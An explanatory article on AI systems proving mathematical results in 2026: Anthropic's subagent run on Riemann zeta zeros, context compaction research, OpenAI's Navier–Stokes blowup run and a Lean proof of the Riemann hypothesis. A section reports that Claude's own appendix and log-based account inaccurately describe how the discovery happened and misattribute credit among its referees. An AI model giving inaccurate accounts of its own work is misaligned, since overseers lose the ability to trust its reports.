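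Aaronson picked out several other results, including a proof that random choices give no real advantage to algorithms with very little memory. Hardly anyone had doubted this, but many people had tried to prove it. Another is a way to compute the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies, in fewer than the roughly n log n steps that had seemed to be the minimum since the 1960s. Aaronson gives the new time as about n(log n)^0.9999999999999, which for a billion data points would save less than one step in a trillion. The result is interesting because it shows that n log n is not the minimum.

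A third result answers a question that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. They asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation on n quantum bits if it had the right lookup table for that operation. Most experts expected the answer to be no, but the model proved that it is yes. As with unit distances, a shared expectation may have kept people from looking for the proof.

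Aaronson thinks mathematicians will find uses for the ideas in all 372 papers if they come to understand them. But the day after the release, it seemed to him that people had understood almost none of the proofs yet, so all these judgements are early. An unfamiliar construction may contain a reusable idea, or it may turn out to be a complicated route to something simpler.

The most prominent number theory result, which Calegari assessed, concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how evenly the primes are spaced. All the zeros whose positions were in doubt lie in a vertical strip of width 1. Under the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open in October, they all lie on the strip's centre line. Before the release, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin sliver at each edge, which narrows higher up the strip. The model's 199-page paper excludes them from an eighth of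 the strip on each side.

This limits the difference between the number of primes below x and the predicted value to roughly x^(7/8). At x = 10¹⁶ that is about 10¹⁴, whereas the full Riemann hypothesis gives about 10⁸. The paper comes with a Lean proof of a nine-line statement that uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, so there is little room for the formal theorem to differ from the intended one.

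Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, called it "a very strong intermediate result" that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. The originality of the method is less certain. The paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for filtering whole numbers by their factors, but presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues link to one commenter who saw "nothing much" new in it.

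The zeta result is also an exception to the three-hour figure. OpenAI said the result did not come from the standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean it needed far more computation.

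## The Riemann zeta run: thirty-one million tokens and the context limit

A three-hour run at 50 tokens a second produces 540,000 tokens, which fit in a context window of one million. The window fills after about 5.6 hours, or sooner if the model also reads papers or the output of its own programs. A system that runs for days therefore has to delete text, store it elsewhere or divide the work among several models. Anthropic's August 2026 run on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function took about a day and a half, and Anthropic published unusually detailed records of it.

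Window sizes vary widely. GPT-5 could take in 272,000 tokens, about an hour and a half of writing at that speed, while Meta's Llama 4 had a window of ten million, or 56 hours. Long windows take a lot of computation and memory to use, because the model draws on all the earlier tokens to produce each new one. Doubling the length of a chain of thought roughly quadruples this part of the computation. According to *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025), the stored data for a million-token chain fills an H100, a common data-centre chip, even when the model is very small.

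### Accuracy falls before the window is full

A model can also lose track of text that is still in its context window. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on simple tasks, keeping the difficulty constant and changing only the amount of text. In one test, models answered 306 questions about a user's past conversations. The full record averaged about 113,000 tokens, and the relevant parts averaged about 300. Every model did much better when given only the relevant parts. Letting the models think first helped with both versions but did not close the gap.

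In another test, models had to copy a text that repeated one word up to 10,000 times, with one different word somewhere in it. All of them got worse as the text grew, and some began to write words that weren't in the original. Misleading sentences also hurt performance more in longer texts. Chroma works on retrieval software, an alternative to giving models very long inputs, so it stood to benefit from these results, but it also published its code.

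*Slipstream* (2026) cites drops in accuracy of 13.9% to 85% on long inputs that contained everything the model needed. *InftyThink+* (2026) attributes such losses to a tendency to miss information in the middle of a text, but Chroma hid a sentence at 11 different positions and found no notable difference between them.

During a long proof, then, a model may overlook a condition that it wrote down hours earlier and can still read.

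### Compaction

*Slipstream* reports that agent systems now replace their earlier work with a summary well before the context window is full. Anthropic recommends summarizing after 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some tasks and after 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex ones.

A single agent that wrote nonstop for 38 hours at 50 tokens a second, and summarized its context every 100,000 tokens, would summarize it 68 times. A detail with a 99% chance of surviving each summary would have about a 50% chance of lasting to the end.

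*KVMem* (2026) explains that some loss is unavoidable because the model has to choose what to keep before it knows what later steps will need. If two different histories produce the same summary, no later step can tell them apart. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) adds that summaries tend to drop exact numbers and exceptions to general rules first. These details can be essential in mathematics. For example, a summary might record that a lemma bounds the error but omit that the lemma holds only for odd numbers.

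*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tracked whether three rules survived repeated compaction. On average, about one was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. Rules that survived the first summary were more likely to survive later ones, since independently losing a third of the remaining rules each time would have left almost none after ten. Agents kept information they could reread from disk, but saving the whole earlier context to a file did not consistently work better than an ordinary summary, perhaps because an agent has to know something is missing before it looks for it.

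An agent can also make up for a poor summary by redoing work, so a test that only checks whether the agent finishes can miss what the summary lost. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) therefore interrupts agents partway through tasks they are known to be able to finish, replaces their history with a summary, and limits how many more steps they can take.

Compaction can also help, because a good summary removes failed attempts that would otherwise distract the model. *ReSum* (2026) trained models to summarise their own reasoning periodically, which raised accuracy by 4% and shortened their chains by 18.6%. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) trained a summariser on chains of only 4,000 tokens. The summariser improved accuracy on mathematics with budgets of 32,000 tokens, and the improvement grew as the budget rose to 128,000. These budgets are far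 smaller than the millions of tokens in a run lasting days.

### Files and subagents

Another approach is to keep the full text outside the context window. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) stored a long input as a variable in a programming environment. The main model received only the input's length and a short sample. It wrote code to inspect parts of the text, and the code could pass those parts to other model calls with fresh windows. The table gives the paper's scores for GPT-5, out of 100.

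| Task | Input, in tokens | GPT-5 alone | With compaction | With fresh calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about computer code | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24 | 58 | 62 |
| Questions across 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0 | 70.5 | 91.3 |
| Totals that depend on nearly every line | 131,000 | 44 | 46 | 56 |
| Answers that depend on nearly every pair of lines | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58 |

Compaction helped most when the input was too long for the window and the answer depended on a few passages. The comparison is somewhat unfair to compaction, because a much smaller model wrote the summaries to save money. The last row is probably weak evidence about compaction, since 32,000 tokens fit easily in GPT-5's window. GPT-5 failed there because it could not compare every pair of lines in one pass, and code that went through the pairs avoided this limit. In all four tasks the model received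 the text at the start, whereas in a research run it writes most of the text itself.

Fresh calls can lose useful information. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a model can pause and pass a subproblem to a child with a separate context window. Only the child's answer comes back, and the system discards its working. Any useful finding beyond what was requested is therefore lost unless the child includes it in the answer.

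Adding more levels of calls doesn't always help. With three levels instead of one, GPT-5's score on the pairs task rose from 58 to 76, but its score on code questions fell from 62 to 58. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, broken output formats and enormous token use.

### Training a model to work in chunks

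Aghajohari and colleagues trained a model to keep reasoning as its earlier text is deleted. The model writes 8,000 tokens, and the system then deletes everything except the question, a short piece of the opening and the last 4,000 tokens. The model writes another 4,000 tokens, and the cycle repeats. Five rounds produce 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens of reasoning, but the context never holds much more than 8,000.

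Training rewards correct final answers, so the model learns to write down, near the end of each chunk, what it will need later, without being told what to carry forward. On contest mathematics, it did at least as well as a model trained with all 24,000 tokens in context. When the researchers allowed more thinking than in training, the ordinary model stopped improving, while the chunked model kept improving up to 128,000 tokens. The chunked model also solved some problems only after about 140,000 tokens.

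Using chunks shortens training more as chains get longer. For chains averaging about 96,000 tokens, the researchers estimated that training on one H100 chip would take 7 months with chunks and 27 months without.

Crosswords showed a weakness of reasoning in chunks, because a solver has to remember every word already in the grid and a chunk may end before the model has copied them all out. Contest problems need less memory, since a solution usually depends on a few intermediate results. Carrying forward 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, may be enough for those problems but not for a proof that needs a lemma from the previous day.

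### The zeta result

Anthropic's run relied mainly on files and on subagents, separate instances of Claude with fresh context windows. The goal was to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on the critical line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported on 10 August that an unreleased version of Claude had not proved the hypothesis but had raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

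Atle Selberg proved in 1942 that a positive share of the zeros lies on the line. Norman Levinson raised the proven share to a third in 1974 with a new method, and others used it to reach 5/12, or 41.6%, in 2020. Claude's proof added more than 25 percentage points, compared with about eight in the 46 years after Levinson's result.

It did so by repairing a different line of work. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) starts from a 1973 argument by Hugh Montgomery, who assumed the Riemann hypothesis was true.

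Several zeros can sit at the same point, and the number at a point is its multiplicity, m. Let N be the total number of zeros in some range, counted with multiplicity. Montgomery used a calculation with prime numbers to show that the sum of m² over the distinct points is at most about 4N/3. At a simple zero, where m = 1, m² equals 2m − 1, and at every other zero it is at least 2m. The sum of m² is therefore at least 2N minus the number of simple zeros, so at least about 2N − 4N/3 = 2N/3 of the zeros are simple.

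The calculation with primes does not need the Riemann hypothesis. Montgomery needed it to interpret the result in terms of zeros, because a zero off the critical line can make negative contributions that cancel positive ones. Farzad Aryan, and then Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, worked out how much of the calculation holds wherever the zeros are. Goldston and Suriajaya recovered the two-thirds figure by assuming only that all zeros lie extremely close to the line. In papers from 2025 and 2026, they asked what would follow if Montgomery's proof could be made to work without the hypothesis.

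Claude's answer uses a matrix, a square table of numbers, with about as many rows as there are zeros in the range. The signs of its eigenvalues, numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space in different directions, give information about the zeros. Each point on the line with a zero can add at most one positive eigenvalue. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, and each pair can add at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue. In 2000, Enrico Bombieri connected the negative eigenvalues with zeros off the line. A formula of André Weil's links the matrix to the primes, which makes it possible to calculate that the eigenvalues add up to about N and their squares to about 4N/3.

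Claude's first version of the proof showed that at least half of the zeros are on the critical line. Suppose there are 100 zeros. The eigenvalues then add up to 100 and their squares to about 133, which is possible only if at least 100²/133, or about 75, of the eigenvalues are positive. Each zero on the line contributes at most one positive eigenvalue, and so does each pair off the line. With 25 pairs off the line and 50 zeros on it, there can be at most 75 positive eigenvalues. With more pairs off the line there would be fewer than 75, so at least 50 zeros must be on it.

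The second version splits the matrix into a part P from the zeros on the line and a part Q from the others. Let r be the number of separate points on the line with a zero, b the number of pairs off it, and S the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the whole matrix. Claude proved that

r ≥ 2 tr P + 4 tr Q − 4b − S,

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues. The two traces add up to N, so the right-hand side equals 4N − 2(tr P + 2b) − S. The expression in brackets is at most N, because each pair off the line uses up at least two zeros. Therefore r is at least 4N − 2N − 4N/3 = 2N/3. A better choice of the functions used to build the matrix raises this to 67.25%. In a revised version dated the next day, Claude strengthened the main theorem to say that these zeros are also simple.

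Anthropic describes the new step as "the courage to treat the entire space", meaning the positive and negative parts together. Earlier attempts had stalled on keeping individual contributions positive. Claude let some be negative and limited their combined effect. The inequality follows in a few lines from a known theorem of John von Neumann. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that this result seemed to provide one.

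The approach has little room left to improve. Claude's paper shows that an argument using only this information about the zeros cannot prove that more than about 68.2% of them lie on the line. Even a share of 100% would not prove the full hypothesis, because infinitely many zeros could lie off the line and still make up a vanishing proportion of the total. Maynard saw no way to extend the approach to the full hypothesis, which was still open in August. A proof found with AI followed in November.

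The run built on the 50 years of thought since Montgomery rather than replacing it. Most of what the proof needed was already in print, and Goldston and Suriajaya had recently identified the remaining obstacle. Claude supplied the missing step, which specialists who knew the problem well had not found.

### Thirty-eight hours and sixty subagents

The 31 million output tokens come from two sessions. In the first, Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. In the second, it coordinated about 60 subagents. Scientific American merges the two sessions, describing the 60 subagents as checking the 650 ideas.

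Anthropic's announcement says that the second session took a day and a half. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, an account that Claude compiled from the logs, reports that the conversation lasted 54 hours over three calendar days and that the final draft of the paper was ready about 38 hours after the conversation began. At 50 tokens a second, a single model would take 172 hours to write 31 million tokens, which would fill a million-token context window 31 times. Anthropic did not publish the number of agent-hours, the cost or how the tokens were divided between the sessions.

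One instance of Claude, the coordinator, talked to the person running the session and wrote briefs for the subagents. Each subagent saw only its brief and the files it was told to read. When a subagent finished, the coordinator usually read its final message but rarely its files, so hours of work took up very little of the coordinator's context window.

| What the subagents turned out to be for | Number |
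|---|---|
| The two key ideas of the proof | 2 |
| Attempts on the Riemann hypothesis that failed or went unused | 30 |
| Work that helped the paper but not the proof | 6 |
| Other results and tools | 7 |
| Checking | 13 |
| Writing the paper | 1 |
| Searching the literature | 1 |

An interruption cancelled two of the 30 before they ran. Anthropic's announcement says that 13 subagents contributed ideas to the two that mattered. This appears to combine the third and fourth rows of the table. The longer account doesn't support it, because some of those 13 worked on separate problems and others started after the first key idea was found.

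The proof grew out of a failed attempt by a subagent called R4 to build a structure that would have implied the Riemann hypothesis. R4 found that a quantity the structure needed to be positive was negative along 21% to 38% of the stretches of the critical line it examined. The coordinator reported this and did nothing more with it for twelve hours, then found a possible use for it. If negative eigenvalues corresponded to zeros off the line, using the primes to bound the number of negative eigenvalues might also bound the number of those zeros.

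It gave this problem to a subagent called E2 at 21:29 UTC on 3 August. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) reports that within about fifty minutes, E2 had concluded that the number of negative eigenvalues was zero wherever it could be calculated, so the plan would not work. At 23:48 it wrote out the whole argument for one half, counting positive eigenvalues instead. It finished at 01:03, after 3 hours and 34 minutes. At 50 tokens a second, that is at most about 640,000 tokens, so E2 may never have needed compaction.

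E2 listed ways it might be wrong, starting with "Too strong to be new". The coordinator was equally doubtful and sent the proof to three referees, also instances of Claude, which each examined a different part and could not see each other's work. They found one real gap, and a fourth referee completed the repair.

The coordinator then briefed a subagent, E2-pairs, to improve on one half. The brief contained Montgomery's argument and correctly identified what the first version had lost, but recommended the wrong remedy. After 91 minutes of silence and an hour of numerical experiments that contradicted the brief, E2-pairs saved the new inequality to a file with a five-line proof. Four minutes later, an infrastructure error stopped it mid-sentence. The coordinator found the file, checked the proof and restarted the subagent, which reached two thirds in eleven minutes. Together, the two key subagents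 had worked for about seven hours.

One referee was at least 99% confident in the inequality but only about 40% confident that the whole result was right. The coordinator recommended that a person read the argument next. Two mathematicians at Anthropic, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then checked it. Another employee, Eric Easley, worked with Claude on a Lean proof, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper.

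### What the encouragement did

Jarred Sumner, the Anthropic employee who ran the session, is not a mathematician. The company describes his messages as mostly encouragement, such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself", and suggests that they helped Claude overcome its initial scepticism. There was no comparison run without the messages, so nobody knows how much they mattered.

Sumner also decided what happened next at several points. After a day of almost entirely negative results, he asked for more ideas, and the coordinator responded with the plan that became E2's brief. Once E2 had reached one half, he wrote "Push it to 2/3". The coordinator had predicted this request three minutes earlier but had not started the work. Sumner suggested the starting points for three early approaches, none of which led to the proof.

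This steered the work but required almost no mathematics. The coordinator had told Sumner at the start that the earlier work contained no partial proof, and later that locating the obstacles was not the same as finding a way past them. Someone who accepted either judgement might have stopped. OpenAI's prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture had a similar purpose, but it told the model in advance not to give up.

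### Why Claude's account may not match the process

Claude recounted the discovery in an appendix to the first version of its paper and again in the longer account. It wrote the longer account afterwards from the logs, and no human wrote or edited any of the text.

The logs leave out the model's private reasoning. E2's transcript has 35 thinking blocks, all empty, so readers can see only how long each pause lasted. The argument for one half appeared after about 37 minutes with almost no output. Half of that argument was already present at 22:31, 77 minutes before E2 wrote it out in full, in a program with an unexplained column for the share of eigenvalues that had to be positive. The transcript cannot show when E2 saw the connection, or what it tried in between without writing it to a file.

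The appendix also differs from the logs. It describes the discovery as an accident and the work behind it as "not aimed at proportions of zeros at all". The method was a surprise, but E2 had been asked in its brief whether the method could reproduce a theorem of exactly that kind, which the brief described as the prize. The appendix also credits the fourth referee with a simplification that, according to the logs, the first referee had proposed. The paper repeats this mistake from the coordinator's summaries.

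Anthropic made a correction of its own on 13 August, when it updated its announcement to credit Aryan's earlier work.

### What the second session inherited

The first session ran about ten days earlier, with around 1,000 short-lived agents. Claude's weights did not change in between, so the second session could learn about the failures only from text. The most important file listed 106 ideas that had survived the first session's tests, with a paragraph on what each one established. These were presumably what remained of the 650.

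The coordinator read a one-line description of each and concluded that none was a partial proof. Some restated known theorems or the hypothesis itself, some were numerical checks, and others were close to tautologies. From then on, the coordinator used the file as a list of things not to repeat. This may have saved time, but nobody measured how much.

According to the longer account, nothing in either version of the proof traces back to the first session, though the account mentions one possible influence. The coordinator had read several entries that described the problem in terms of the signs of a finite matrix, which is close to the idea behind E2's brief. No one can tell from the logs whether those entries prompted the idea.

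R4's failure in the second session was clearly useful, because E2 received R4's report, notes and code and could check the calculation and discover that R4's operator was not the one the new plan needed. A one-line entry saying that R4 had failed would not have allowed this. The 650 earlier ideas may have included equally useful calculations, but the coordinator saw only short descriptions of the 106 that had survived.

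## Navier–Stokes: 88 hours of clock time, about 100 years of agent time

Anthropic's zeta run used 31 million tokens. A month later, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run used about 130 billion, over 4,000 times as many.

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as a continuous material rather than separate molecules. They include viscosity, the internal friction that evens out differences in speed. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. If it doesn't, it develops a singularity, meaning here that the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

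The official problem has four versions, and solving any one of them counts. A and B require a proof that flows with no outside force stay smooth. C and D require a proof that some flow breaks down, and they allow an outside force as long as it is smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof of C and D, which solves the problem by showing that a singularity can form.

### A vortex with finite energy

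In OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth force sets it moving, and its speed becomes unlimited as time approaches 1. The equation is

∂ₜu + (u · ∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f,

where u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f the outside force. Anyone can choose an incompressible flow first and then use the left-hand side to calculate what force it needs. If the speed becomes infinite, the force usually does too. The difficulty is to find a flow in which the separate terms become infinite but cancel so closely that the force stays smooth.

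OpenAI's flow is a vortex in which fluid spirals inward and escapes along the axis, while the core gets smaller and faster. With time τ left, the core's radius is roughly τ^(1/2), its height τ^(1/2 − h) and its speed τ^(−1/2 − h), where h is a fixed positive number below 1/100. The core's energy is about its volume, τ^(3/2 − h), times its speed squared, which gives τ^(1/2 − 3h). This shrinks to zero as τ does, so the speed can grow without limit while the energy stays finite.

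In a ring around the core, where the vortex meets slower fluid, the vortex alone would need an infinite force. The proof adds small ripples, which are started by a tiny outside force and grow by taking energy from the difference in speed between neighbouring layers. The ripples carry momentum across the ring, which cancels the infinite part of the required force. Viscosity later damps them, and finer ripples replace them as the singularity approaches.

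### From 1 to 5 September

OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones and a few other hard questions. The agents worked in groups and could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and message others in their own group. Unlike with the cycle double cover conjecture, OpenAI did not have to guess the answer in advance, because it gave some groups versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem and others C and D.

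OpenAI also gave the agents some easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI says nearly 100 agents worked on it together for about 50 hours, though news reports differ on the number of agents. The agents found a singularity that needs no outside force. In OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation*, a flow amplifies a small wave until the wave is steep enough to amplify a still smaller one, and the process repeats without end.

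After seeing this result, OpenAI's staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and put the Euler solution in their prompts. During the run, they also switched the agents to a version of the model with more training. Once the groups had explored different approaches, the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had around 10,000 agents and received this kind of guidance. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first launch. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

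People therefore steered this run much more than the single-prompt runs of October. They decided when to concentrate on one problem, which earlier result to build on and when the groups should exchange ideas. According to OpenAI, though, the follow-up prompts drew on results the agents themselves had produced.

### How many years of work

If 10,000 agents had all worked on Navier–Stokes for the full 88 hours, they would have spent 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work. This is an upper limit. The true figure is probably lower, because the 88 hours began when agents were first launched on all the problems, and many moved to Navier–Stokes only after the Euler result. A separate estimate divides the total of 130 billion tokens (13 million per agent) by a writing speed to get the time one agent would have needed.

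| Assumption | Agent-hours | Years of continuous work |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 agents worked for all 88 hours | 880,000 | 100 |
| 10,000 agents worked only for the last 38 hours, after a 50-hour Euler run | 380,000 | 43 |
| Agents wrote 130 billion tokens at 50 a second | 722,000 | 82 |
| Agents wrote 130 billion tokens at 100 a second | 361,000 | 41 |

All four estimates come to several decades. The second leaves out agents that worked on Navier–Stokes from the start, and the last two leave out time spent waiting for programs to run.

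The run took decades of agent work, however much human time it replaced, and it fitted into less than four days only because the agents worked in parallel. Each agent wrote about thirteen million tokens on average, which is within the range that Leech and colleagues estimated for a single October result. In tokens, the run was more like thousands of October runs that shared their findings than one extremely long run. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, or about 270 each, which averages one message for every 48,000 or so tokens written.

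OpenAI used decades of agent time, but the proof may have needed far less. Many agents probably repeated each other's work or followed ideas that failed, and OpenAI did not report a comparison with fewer agents. The Euler proof took at most 5,000 agent-hours, or about seven months of continuous work.

The cost also looks closer to that of years of human work than hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI executives, the cost was in the "millions of dollars". Even $2 million would pay a mathematician $130,000 a year for about 15 years. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems. The 170 billion not used on Navier–Stokes went to Euler and to problems for which OpenAI announced no solution.

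### The human programme

The agents started from work much more recent than Leray's of 1934. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces their approach to Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most researchers were using computers to look for singularities and then proving that the numerical errors were small enough. In his 2021 thesis, Martínez-Zoroa developed methods that needed no computer. By 2023 he and Córdoba had produced a singularity in the Euler equations, but only with a rough outside force.

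Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains the strategy with an abstract equation N(u) = f, where u is the flow and f the force it needs. Start with a smooth flow and add a small, rapidly varying correction, so that

N(u_low + u_high) = f_low + f_high.

The correction u_high should be fairly large and the extra force f_high very small. Repeating this with finer and finer corrections can make the flow singular while the total force stays under control. Each correction grows mainly because the larger flow amplifies it exponentially, and it barely affects the larger flow in return, as Tao (2026) noted in a shorter post. The remaining obstacle was that infinitely many small, smooth forces can add up to a rough one.

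Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, took up this approach about a year before OpenAI's run. He worked with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, who joined in a personal capacity, and they used several companies' AI models, including OpenAI's. Progress was slow for most of the year. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations can develop a singularity with a smooth force, and they spent the following weeks trying to make it readable. They announced it on 7 September, together with results on two simpler equations, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement.

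| Who | Time | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|
| Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | Several years | Euler, with a rough force |
| Buckmaster and Alpöge, with AI models | About a year | Euler, with a smooth force |
| Nearly 100 OpenAI agents | About 50 hours | Euler, with no force |
| About 10,000 OpenAI agents | At most 88 hours | Navier–Stokes, with a smooth force |

Each group could use whatever earlier groups had published, so the times in the table are not for the same task. Buckmaster and Alpöge also spent part of their year working with weaker models than the one OpenAI used in September.

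### How much the run started from

Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied the rumours about the proof's origins and said the model had solved Euler independently, by totally different means. The magazine adds that the Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair published it, and that nobody accessed the pair's user data. OpenAI could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely.

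Public evidence doesn't settle whether the pair's unpublished work helped. The rumour certainly helped, because it prompted OpenAI to try the Millennium problems that week. The published programme probably helped too. OpenAI's Euler paper cites Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa repeatedly and notes that they also used one layer of swirling fluid to amplify a smaller one. The Navier–Stokes agents had the Euler solution in their prompts, although the historical introduction to the Navier–Stokes paper doesn't mention the two mathematicians. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, told Quanta Magazine that the pair were the heroes of the story.

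Part of the Navier–Stokes proof looks different from their approach. Their fine corrections barely affect the larger flow, whereas OpenAI's ripples work only because they push back on the vortex. For this step, OpenAI's paper cites other work in which mathematicians used rapid oscillations to produce a required internal stress.

Tao's post of 7 September, written before OpenAI announced its proof, is the best evidence of how close people were. He thought the pair's method was highly likely to extend to Navier–Stokes and that a singularity looked very feasible in the near future. The pair also had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of the equations. The run may therefore have replaced only months of further work by people with AI tools, though this is a guess, since promising methods in this field have stalled before. The unforced Euler result is harder to explain as finishing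 someone else's project, because it needed no outside force and the pair had not yet proved it.

This expectation was recent. Córdoba told Quanta that ten years earlier, nobody had believed in a singularity for Navier–Stokes. As late as June 2026, *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) described new results as a challenge to AI's promise in this area and a sign of "a more human path forward".

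### Reading the proof, and removing the force

People then had to study a 166-page manuscript. Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians felt they were not learning much from it, according to Brumfiel's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, of Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote a two-part exposition. The second part, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), covers the ripples.

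By 27 November they also had a shorter proof. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) keeps two of OpenAI's ideas. One confines changes in the vortex's shape to a limited region, and the other lets two families of ripples supply the required stress. The paper removes several stages from the construction of the vortex and replaces OpenAI's long series of corrections to the ripples with a single calculation at each range of scales. The simplified proof is still more than 110 pages long. Any count of the human time that the result required should include those eleven weeks.

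Some experts regarded the outside force as a loophole. Scientific American reported in September that many of them imagine the problem without a force, and that nobody knew whether the method could work in that case. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity with no outside force, again with heavy use of AI and a Lean proof.

They did it in a different way. Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they used a computer to build an approximate flow that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Experts had long considered this approach one of the likely ways to solve the problem, and it is closer to the computer-based work that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had departed from. Tao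 considered the general strategy clear but thought the paper needed more work to count as a professionally written proof.

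## The Riemann hypothesis: a checked proof that people cannot yet read

Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the same day that he and Buckmaster announced their unforced Navier–Stokes singularity. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that there was no paper. Alpöge had posted a four-page note and the proof itself, written only in Lean. The proof was about 17 million lines long. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thought this was probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

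### What the hypothesis says

Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for s above 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

At s = 2, for example, the sum is π²/6, or about 1.645. Leonhard Euler found that multiplying one factor, 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), for each prime p gives the same number. Dunn (2026) explains why in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*. The factor for 2 is the sum of the terms for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the factor for 3 is the sum of the terms for 1, 3, 9 and so on. Multiplying the two gives exactly one term for each number built from 2s and 3s. Every whole number is a product of primes in only one way, so multiplying all the factors gives the whole sum. The zeta function therefore contains information about the primes, although it is defined as a sum over all whole numbers.

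Mathematicians extend the zeta function to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that all its nontrivial zeros lie on the line where the real part is 1/2, the centre of the strip that contains them.

Each zero adds a wave to the difference between the actual and predicted numbers of primes. If the zero has real part β, the wave's height at X grows roughly like X^β. OpenAI's October result showed that no zeros lie in the outer eighth of the strip on either side, so it limited the difference to about X^(7/8). If every zero is on the centre line, the limit falls to about √X, and the primes are spread as evenly as they can be.

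Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so the result itself surprised nobody. Alpöge's release also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the claim to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. These describe primes of particular kinds, such as those ending in 7.

### Checking 17 million lines

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared one day after the release and expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same output. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

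Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they never accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound. This makes it very unlikely that the proof exploits a flaw in Lean.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein reports a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems use.

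People still had to read what the theorems say. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* works through the twenty or so lines that state them. The line about the zeta function comes from Mathlib, but the release supplies its own statements for Dirichlet L-functions. These apply only to zeros strictly inside the strip, and would be false without that condition because some L-functions have real zeros on the strip's left edge. A reader can check these lines in an afternoon without understanding any of the other 17 million.

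### From a simpler setting to whole numbers

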